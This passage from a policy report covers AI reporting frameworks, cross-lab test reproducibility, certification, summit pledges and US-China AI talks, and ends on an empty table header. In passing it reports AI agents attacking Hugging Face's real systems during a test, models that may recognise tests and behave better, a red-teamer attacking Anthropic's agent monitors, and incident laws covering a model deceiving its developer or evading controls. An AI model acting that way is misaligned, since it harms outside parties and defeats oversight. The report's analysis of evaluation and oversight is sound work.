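The OECD launched a second version of the form on 28 May 2026. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice. The form also covers AI agents and separates organisations that develop models from those that build applications or use them (OECD (2026)). The hiring tool's maker would answer as an application developer and could skip questions about training a frontier model.

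More than 50 organisations promised to complete the new form. By 19 November, the OECD list included 35 reports for 2026, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Mistral and SoftBank had promised a report but not yet published one. Some listed organisations, such as a preparatory school in South Korea, have little to do with advanced AI development. No Chinese company is on the list.

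The framework has a bigger weakness than participation, which is that nobody checks whether the answers are true. In its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD undertook to confirm only that an organisation had answered every question and that its links worked. If an organisation ticks the box for bias testing, an employer still can't tell from that whether the tool passed.

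Companies can at least reuse some of the work. OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by two researchers at the French safety group CeSIA, reports that 80% of the framework's questions concern something that EU rules also cover. Of those questions, 58% match the EU requirements strongly or partly, which is about 46% of all the questions. A company can use evidence it has prepared for the EU in its report, but the report is less useful to a European regulator, who would want to see the evidence behind the answers.

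The framework does not seem to have become a priority for G7 leaders. Bitter does not mention the Hiroshima process in his account of the Évian summit, where the leaders promised common standards for assessing AI. The OECD had launched the new version less than three weeks earlier, at an event alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. If the leaders want comparable information from companies, they could make the existing form compulsory in their own countries.

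### Whether two laboratories get the same result

A report or certificate is only as reliable as the test behind it, and even a simple bias test can give different results in different laboratories. Suppose the hiring tool, over a very large number of applications, shortlists 50% of men and 42% of women. The ratio is 0.84, so the tool should pass the four-fifths test. But a laboratory tests only a sample, which may by chance give a ratio below 0.8. The table shows how often this would happen if each laboratory drew its own sample at random.

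| Applications from each group | Chance that a laboratory fails the tool | Chance that two laboratories disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

With 100 applications from each group, two honest and competent laboratories would disagree almost half the time. A common method therefore has to specify the number of applications as well as the groups to compare. The laboratories could avoid this by using the same applications, but then makers could adjust their tools to do well on them.

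AI safety institutes have faced harder versions of this problem. The members of their international network, founded in November 2024, are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. China is not a member. In the first joint exercise that month, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models for its academic knowledge, its tendency to make up answers and its performance in several languages.

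In the second exercise, in early 2025, the institutes examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

In the third and largest exercise, the institutes tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International joint testing exercise*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the exercise's two parts.

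In the first part, the institutes checked whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. They gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. One model behaved safely in about 57% of cases and the other in about 35%, each in its best language. The best results in an earlier exercise, which used ordinary conversations, were about 99%. The models, topics and amounts of data differed between the exercises, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model that is safe as a chatbot may not be safe as an agent.

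The institutes also tested whether AI models could do the grading, since people take a long time to read thousands of records. Two other models acted as judges, and human graders checked their verdicts. One judge disagreed with the humans in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages the judges were too lenient.

Suppose human graders pass an agent in 400 of 1,000 runs, and the better judge disagrees with them about 230 runs. If the judge passes 200 runs that the humans failed and fails 30 that they passed, it will pass 570 runs in total. The 200–30 split is invented, but with it a country using the human graders would publish a score of 40%, while a country using the judge would publish 57% for the same agent and the same behaviour.

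In the second part, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia measured how well two other models could carry out cyberattacks, and varied the test settings to see how they affected the results. Some settings had very little effect. When the institutes doubled the amount of text an agent could process in each attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (the pieces of words that models work with), the agents solved almost no additional tasks. But when they raised the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, one model became less accurate while the other hardly changed. Two institutes that used different temperatures might therefore agree about one model and disagree about the other.

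Faults in the test software were another source of error. The agents ran into them in 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. If an agent failed 60 of 100 tasks and ran into a fault in 40% of those, its score without the faults could have been between 40 and 64. A score that is too low is a serious problem in a test of dangerous capabilities because it makes a model look less dangerous than it is.

UK AISI presents these results as lessons about testing, not as a ranking of models. The exercise covered few models and had little time and limited statistical power. It does show that the institutes can find out why their results differ, which they need to do before relying on each other's tests. For now, a regulator that accepted a foreign test of an AI agent would need to know the settings, the judge and the software faults as well as the score.

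The network has since dropped "safety" from its name. After meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The US member hosted the San Diego meeting and said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, NIST (2026) reported. But UK AISI does not name the United States among the participants in the third exercise, even though most leading developers are American.

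In 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, the network completed its first best-practice document, which is for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose tests, keep results comparable and draw out what a model can really do. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) does not mention a fourth joint test. The guidance is useful to the hiring tool's laboratory in Singapore, but only another joint test could show whether institutes that follow it get more similar results.

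### Who checks the assessors

Even when a test is good, an employer in Germany needs some reason to trust a laboratory or auditor it has never heard of. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. ISO (2025) explains that it adds to the general rules for certification bodies because auditors need specialised knowledge of matters such as data quality and AI ethics. Accreditors can use it to decide which certification bodies to approve. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes AI management certification as a new market.

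Some certificates were issued before the rules. AWS, for example, received its certificate eight months earlier, so its auditor must have worked under more general requirements. Two certificates against the same standard may therefore represent different amounts of scrutiny, though this does not make the AWS certificate worthless.

The UK's national accreditor, UKAS, has brought together accreditors, testing companies, standards bodies and researchers from several countries in the AI Quality Infrastructure Consortium. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the consortium, writes that it promotes ISO/IEC 42001 and is working on a framework of skills for AI assessors. He describes mutual recognition of AI certificates as an ambition not yet achieved. The consortium's partners include the TIC Council, which represents companies that sell testing and certification. These companies know the work well, but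 they would also earn money if governments made testing and certification compulsory.

The British government wants independent AI assurance to become its own industry. In November 2024, it estimated that 524 companies supplied AI assurance in the UK, and launched a platform to help businesses identify the risks of the AI they use. It also proposed AI Management Essentials, a free self-assessment tool that it hoped to build into government purchasing later. Its September 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance included an £11 million innovation fund and a group of experts to write a code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession. The government thought it was too early to accredit assurance companies because there were not yet agreed standards to check them against.

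The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and society, questioned how far the AI assurance industry could develop without regulation. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace* summarises the institute's July 2025 report, which is based on interviews with people in the field. The interviewees had no generally accepted standards for assessing systems and disagreed about who should write them, and several thought their own organisation should lead. They also doubted that companies had enough reason to pay for assurance unless the law required it or made them liable for harm. One interviewee who worked on certifying audits thought compulsory audits would be the simplest way to build the profession.

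The institute did see some potential in voluntary action. Volvo designed the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent for free, and laws requiring seat belts followed. But the institute also pointed to Volkswagen, whose internal assurance standards did not stop it from cheating on emissions. Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being tested and reduced its emissions until the test ended. AI testers similarly worry that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in normal use. The institute concluded that assurance needs accountability and enforcement.

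New York's audit law, which few follow, supports the institute's view, but it also suggests that a legal duty is not enough if officials do not check who has to comply. A British certificate for the hiring tool would therefore be more useful abroad if the government investigated complaints about certified products and withdrew certificates from those that failed. The roadmap's skills framework and code of ethics would make assessors more competent and honest, but would not give anyone the power to investigate complaints or withdraw certificates.

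### What medical devices have that AI lacks

A few governments already give legal weight to AI frameworks from elsewhere. A Texas law in force since January 2026 lets companies use compliance with the NIST framework, or another recognised one, as part of their defence. Colorado's 2024 act would have treated ISO/IEC 42001 similarly, but the state repealed the act. Neither law requires officials to accept a foreign certificate without further checks.

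The AI Act allows assessors outside the EU to carry out official conformity assessments if their country has an agreement with the EU. But the EU's existing mutual recognition agreements mostly cover older kinds of products, such as machinery and telecoms equipment. Its trade agreement with the UK does not provide for mutual recognition of conformity assessments, so the British authorities might not accept tests by the Munich laboratory in the earlier example, and the German authorities might not accept tests by a British one.

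Cooperation is much further advanced for medical devices. Since 2017, regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States have run the Medical Device Single Audit Program. A company that makes insulin pumps, for example, hires one approved auditor to check it against ISO 13485, an international quality management standard for device makers, and against the additional requirements of each country where it sells. All the regulators can then use the same report. Canada requires this audit for most classes of device, and the United States accepts it in place of routine inspections. Each regulator still decides for itself whether to allow the pump onto its market.

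The programme works because the regulators already had much in common. All five countries require device makers to manage quality, and the regulators jointly inspect the auditors. Laboratories can also use detailed standards for the products themselves. DQS's *Updated EU harmonised standards under MDR* reports that the EU's list includes standards for electrical equipment and the biological safety of materials.

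| Condition | Medical devices | AI such as the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Similar legal duties | All five countries require a quality system | The EU will from December 2027; Britain and the US have no general equivalent |
| Common management standard | ISO 13485, with about 31,000 certificates in 2024 | ISO/IEC 42001, which does not give a presumption of conformity in the EU |
| Agreed product tests | Many, for specific materials and equipment | Few, and results can depend on the tester's choices |
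| Oversight of assessors | Regulators jointly inspect the auditors | International rules for auditors since July 2025, but no joint inspections by regulators |
| Control of changes | Makers must document changes and get approval for important ones | Tools may change whenever a supplier updates the model they use |

The last difference, that an AI system can change after it is checked, would remain even if governments fixed the others. An insulin pump that passes a test in March is usually the same pump in June. The hiring tool might run on another company's model, which that company could update without asking the tool's maker. The United States and the EU partly address this by letting makers describe certain future changes in advance, so that they do not need a new approval each time, but this works only for changes the maker can foresee.

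Medical devices also show the danger of trusting a certificate too much. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants with a European certificate based partly on audits of its quality system. The company filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from the auditors until French inspectors discovered it in 2010. The certificate was valid across the EU, so women in many countries had received the implants. A buyer who treats an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that an AI system is safe would make a similar mistake.

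A country can also stop recognizing another's safety checks for reasons unrelated to quality. Until May 2021, the EU and Switzerland accepted each other's certificates for medical devices. The EU then refused to update the arrangement because of a dispute over its wider relationship with Switzerland, and Swiss companies had to appoint representatives in the EU and change their labels. Companies would face the same risk if a government made its recognition of AI safety checks depend on an alliance or on access to chips.

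If governments want to start relying on each other's AI checks, audits of how companies manage AI are more promising than tests of the models. Auditors already have an international standard to check against and rules for their own work, and the single audit programme shows how to add national requirements without repeating the whole audit. The hiring tool's maker could have one auditor check ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 and whatever Britain or Colorado added. But regulators outside the EU would first need a legal reason to ask for the audit. Even then, each would have to examine the bias test itself until laboratories in different countries can reliably get the same result from it.

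## Whether summit promises changed what companies and governments did

While regulators cannot rely on each other's tests, they have to judge frontier AI developers largely by what the companies promise and publish. The summits have produced many promises, but people who ask whether these worked often confuse three results: a company publishes a document because it promised to, it changes its behaviour (for example, by holding back a model it would otherwise have released), and the danger to the public falls. A company can publish the document without changing its behaviour, and it can change its behaviour without reducing the danger.

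### What became of each promise

| Summit | Promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Britain and the United States would set up AI safety institutes | Both did, and later renamed them |
| Bletchley, 2023 | Four developers would let governments test models before release | One had given Britain's institute access by April 2024; joint British and American tests followed late that year |
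| Bletchley, 2023 | Experts would write an international report on AI risks | Interim report in May 2024, full reports in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| Seoul, 2024 | Companies would publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit | 12 of 20 signatories had done so by December 2025 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU would develop shared thresholds for severe risks | No shared thresholds by December 2026 |
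| Seoul, 2024 | Ten countries and the EU would cooperate on safety science | A network of institutes, which has run three joint tests |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries would support inclusive and sustainable AI | A new foundation for public-interest AI, but few undertakings that anyone could check |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Developers would share data on how people use AI and test models in more languages | No outside review like those of the Seoul promises |

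Developers were slow to keep the testing promise. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British institute pre-release access to their models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The promise did not specify when an institute would receive a model or how much its testers could see. In August 2024 the American institute signed formal agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and by the end of the year the two institutes had tested a model from each company before its release. The Bletchley promise helped the institutes ask for access, but they needed more detailed agreements to get it reliably.

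Governments have done worse than companies at setting the thresholds they promised in Seoul. Ministers agreed to work out together when a model's capabilities would pose a severe risk without safeguards, for instance by helping someone build a chemical or biological weapon (UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). More than two years later, the leaders who signed the September 2026 appeal were still asking for an institution that could act when models crossed agreed thresholds. Governments had the harder task because 27 of them have to agree on a threshold, while a company can choose its own.

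The International AI Safety Report has come out before each summit since Bletchley. About 100 experts work on it, and it summarises the evidence without recommending policies. This makes its influence hard to trace, because almost any policy could be a response to the evidence and governments need not mention the report. The first full edition appeared 12 days before the Paris summit, which still focused mostly on investment. The hosts had set the agenda months earlier, so the report had little chance to change it.

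### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish frontier safety frameworks is the easiest to check, because it had a deadline and a fairly detailed text. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces all eight undertakings in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it chose them. It would also describe the safeguards that would keep risks below the thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. If no safeguards could keep the risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or release the model at all. The other undertakings concern investment in safety, responsibility inside the company, public reporting and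 the role of outsiders.

For example, one threshold in Anthropic's policy covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a biological weapon, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). If tests show that a new model can provide such help, the company has to add stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model.

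Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. The UK government last added names to its list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

Publishing a safety policy was the simplest part of the Seoul commitments. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted 12 companies that had done so, or 60% of the signatories. Ten of them had signed in Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Magic and Nvidia signed later. Nearly all 12 had published something by the Paris summit, although xAI's document was still a draft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute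 in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung appear on neither list.

Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no public framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to give a framework to the European Commission's AI Office, so the office may have a framework that Mistral hasn't published.

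### How reviewers scored the frameworks

METR looked for nine elements in each of the 12 policies. All 12 describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for stopping a release, and eight give conditions for stopping development. Under the Seoul text, all signatories were supposed to set thresholds and promise to stop. Of the 20 signatories, 45% had published capability thresholds and 40% had published conditions for stopping development. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, so it has some interest in their success, but anyone can check its counts against the documents.

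Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, applied a much harder test. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

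They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Suppose there were only two criteria, and one company scored 50% and 10% while another scored 10% and 40%. Their averages would be 30% and 25%, and the ceiling would be 45%. The real ceiling was 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying commitments competitors have already made.

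The gap was widest in governance, where the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer. Banks ordinarily have both, and an AI company could adopt them without new science. Other weaknesses will be harder to fix. No company scored above 10% for having a process to find kinds of risk nobody has thought of yet, and all scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept.

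Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies promise in their frameworks, and a company could do more or less than it promises, so a low score does not prove that a company is careless. They also checked whether a framework included a process, but not whether the process was any good. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

The Future of Life Institute's index covers behaviour as well as documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. The highest overall grade was a C+, which Anthropic received with a score of 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, so another panel might well have given different grades. Two of the ten indicators on information sharing are whether the company answered the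 institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call, organised by the institute, to prohibit superintelligence for now. Neither affects the separate grade for safety frameworks.

| Company | Policy says when it would stop development (METR, December 2025) | Score for framework (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) | Grade for framework (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B− |
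| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | C |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | C− |
| xAI | No | 16% | D |
| Z.ai | No framework | Not scored | D− |
| Mistral | No framework | Not scored | F |

The reviewers broadly agree on how the companies rank. They also agree that even the best frameworks let a company decide what its promises mean in difficult cases. At the bottom of the index, signing in Seoul did not go with better grades. Alibaba did not sign and received a D−, the same as Z.ai and better than Mistral, both of which signed.

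Companies have a similar record on other voluntary promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored 16 companies on the eight promises that the Biden administration obtained in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores can't be compared directly with SaferAI's scores for the Seoul promises, because Wang and colleagues measured companies against what they had promised, while SaferAI measured frameworks against the standards of older industries. The study also relied on public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail.

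Participation is the closest measure for the G7's reporting framework. Of the six companies based in G7 countries that the Future of Life Institute's index covers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted a report, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had not. In all three cases, half to two-thirds of the promised or expected disclosure took place, and largely the same companies did best.

### Broken and weakened promises

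Some companies published a framework and then did not follow it. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. xAI had also set specific capability thresholds in its draft framework. Grok 4 exceeded the threshold for cyberattacks, and xAI published a final framework in August that no longer contained the thresholds.

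Google faced a similar complaint in August 2025, when 60 British politicians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. The company had made its model Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published the safety information weeks later. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The dispute was partly about whether an "experimental" version counts as a release, a term the Seoul text does not define.

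The larger change is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, without committing to follow them alone. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Axios concluded in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

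The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, so a revised framework is not automatically a breach. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, which goes against the text. A pause that depends on what competitors do is also hard to reconcile with it, because the signatories promised, without an exception for competition, not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds.

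Companies have mostly kept the promises that were easy to keep and retreated from the hard one, as the payoff table for a collaboration problem would predict. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they would support a pause if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. A company would make such an offer if it wanted to be careful but feared being the only one, or if it never expected to have to stop.

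### From the Seoul text to law

Governments have since written parts of the promise into law. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives companies a way to meet duties they have under the AI Act whether or not they sign. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

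| | Seoul commitments | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish it | Give it to the AI Office | Publish it and comply with it | As in California |
| Thresholds | Chosen by the company, with a public explanation | Measurable risk tiers, including one that the model has not reached | Chosen and described by the company | As in California |
| If the risk is too high | Do not develop or release the model | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Follow the company's own framework | Follow the company's own framework |
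| Serious incidents | No deadline for reports | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Penalties | None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, and $3 million for repeated violations |

All three keep the basic method of the Seoul text, in which developers write down their thresholds and safeguards and outsiders can then hold them to what they wrote. They differ most on the promise to stop, and only the EU code keeps something close to it. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that replaced much of the text with California's.

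SB 53 legally requires companies to follow their own frameworks, which were not binding before. The law may also encourage companies to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic loosened its pause pledge the month after the law took effect. There is no evidence that the law was the reason, but other companies' lawyers will see the advantage of cautious wording.

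A developer could satisfy all three laws with one framework by meeting the strictest requirement on each point. It would use the measurable tiers of the EU code, publish the document as California requires, and cover every risk on either list, including harmful manipulation, which is in the EU code but missing from most existing frameworks. Anthropic has already tried something similar with its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, which addresses both the AI Act and SB 53, though Anthropic also kept its older policy.

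Incident reports are harder to combine. California and New York both define a "critical safety incident" as a theft of model weights or a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. But their deadlines differ. If a developer learned on a Monday morning that its model had secretly evaded its controls in a way that made a catastrophe much more likely, it would have until Thursday morning to report to New York and more than a week longer to report to California. The EU might not require a report if the model had caused no serious harm. However, the EU counts serious damage to property as a serious incident, while the American laws cover such damage only if it is part of a catastrophe.

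The break-in at Hugging Face may not meet these definitions. OpenAI's agents attacked another company's real systems, but they injured nobody, and the damage was probably far below the $1 billion that California treats as catastrophic. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to produce it. The agents were taking part in a test of cyberattacks, and lawyers could argue about whether that exempts what they did outside it.

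The three laws are therefore interoperable but not harmonised. A frontier developer can reuse most of its written framework but needs a separate reporting procedure for each authority. The maker of the hiring tool has none of these duties, because they apply only to companies that develop the most powerful models.

### What the Seoul summit added

Companies had begun to write such policies before governments met in Seoul. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, four days before the summit opened. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counted these three among the 16 signatories. The Seoul summit could therefore have prompted at most nine of the 12 frameworks that now exist.

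The summit promise probably led several companies to publish safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) found only four published frameworks in September 2024, the fourth being Magic's. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon then published theirs in the first days of February 2025, just before or during the Paris summit, and xAI released a draft. Six companies on two continents would be unlikely to finish in the same fortnight without a common deadline.

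The summit had less effect in China. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed but did not publish safety frameworks, nor did DeepSeek or Alibaba, which had not signed. Chinese rules already require companies to report certain incidents to the authorities, and the companies may have seen little use in a public document written for foreign readers. Nearly every large Western developer signed, so there is no comparable group of non-signers to show what those developers would have done without the summit.

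The additional frameworks are also less detailed. Stelling and colleagues' scores average 29% for the three companies that had a policy before the summit and 16% for the nine that published one later. Some of the nine do not build frontier models, so they may need less extensive plans. Still, the Seoul commitments seem to have done more to increase the number of companies with frameworks than to make the frameworks more detailed.

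Lawmakers would probably have regulated frontier models without the summit. The European Parliament had approved the AI Act in March 2024, two months before the summit, with duties to assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful models. In California, a bill that required developers to write safety protocols was before the legislature in February 2024. The governor vetoed it that September, and SB 53 was its more modest successor. The summit did give lawmakers a common form for the frameworks and a dozen examples showing that companies could write them.

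The US administration has also started using deadlines. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 contained no dates and no enforcement, though President Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety monitoring teams by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their safety controls by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). As in Seoul, the deadlines apply to the step that outsiders can see most easily, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

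Developers also continue to sign new promises. That same month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia accepted ten "Dumfries House Principles" for responsible development, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

### Whether behaviour changed and risk fell

The Future of Life Institute reported that more than a year after the Paris deadline, Anthropic and Meta had put most of the measures in their frameworks into practice, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still working on theirs. The institute relied largely on the companies' own accounts, which it could not check.

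A few changes are visible from outside. In early 2026, METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Few companies would have allowed this in 2023. Anthropic also restricted access to its model Mythos, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, some in runs that cost less than $50. A safety framework should produce this kind of restraint, but Anthropic had a framework before the Seoul summit, and even without one it would have had strong commercial and legal reasons to restrict such a model.

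Other company practices have changed little. The index's reviewers found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written rule requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. It also indicated that outside testers had finished their work only after its staff had begun using the model widely. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and dangerous capabilities. The group reported in February 2026 that they had done so, but did not say which companies had shared what.

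OpenAI's framework had the second-highest score when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Duball cites a New York Times report that staff had raised security concerns months earlier and that executives had asked for faster testing. The framework evidently did not prevent this failure, but one incident cannot show that frameworks are useless, because nobody can count the accidents they prevented.

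It is even harder to tell whether the total risk has fallen, because the models have changed so much. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to misuse a model in its first year and 2% succeed, which makes 20 cases. Better safeguards then cut the success rate to 1%, but a more capable model attracts 3,000 attempts, so there are 30 cases. Harm has risen by half, although there would have been 60 cases without the safeguards. These figures are invented, but real incident counts would be hard to interpret for the same reason. The serious incidents of 2026 show that voluntary promises did not keep risk low, but not whether it would have been higher without them.

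The new laws should provide better evidence. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents that developers report to it. But the law defines incidents narrowly, so the summary may leave out near misses, such as the one at Hugging Face, that other developers could learn the most from.

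## Whether rival powers can agree and check each other

Chinese law and state laws in California and New York have little power over developers in the other country. Only the US and Chinese governments together could set limits for nearly everyone who can build a frontier model. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. They have agreed on little so far, and their governments describe parts of what they agreed differently.

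### The talks of 2024 and 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement and did not arrange a second round. Afterwards the United States said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while China said it had protested against American restrictions on its AI industry. The delegations were also mismatched, since technology officials from the White House and the State Department led the American one and the foreign ministry's head of North American affairs led the Chinese one. That November, President Biden and President Xi did agree that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that statement.

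AI was back on the agenda when the United States and China met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models from hostile non-state groups, Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Bessent thought Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. A dialogue on AI was due to follow over the summer. Chinese and American teams discussed the subject shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

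The Washington summit produced the firmest result, because both governments published it. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence (SI)" and a channel for SI incidents. SI is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the White House said China had agreed to use it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same dialogue and channel but called the technology artificial intelligence throughout. The difference is harmless in a press release, but in a binding text "SI incident" could mean an incident with any AI system or only with the most advanced.

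The governments did not say what the channel is for in practice. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. These gaps matter because, in a case like the break-in at Hugging Face, Washington might have seen no reason to warn Beijing about agents that attacked an American company, although Chinese developers could have used the warning to check their own tests.

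On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent.

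Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of SI. Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reports that he had claimed in September that China shared his opposition to guardrails. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting does not fit that claim. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for more coordination against AI's security risks and says AI must always remain under human control.

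The day after the meeting, Bessent announced a further agreement, on military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him describing it in two ways in one interview. He said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Only the first description would cover a ship's gun that shoots down missiles automatically. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

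| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
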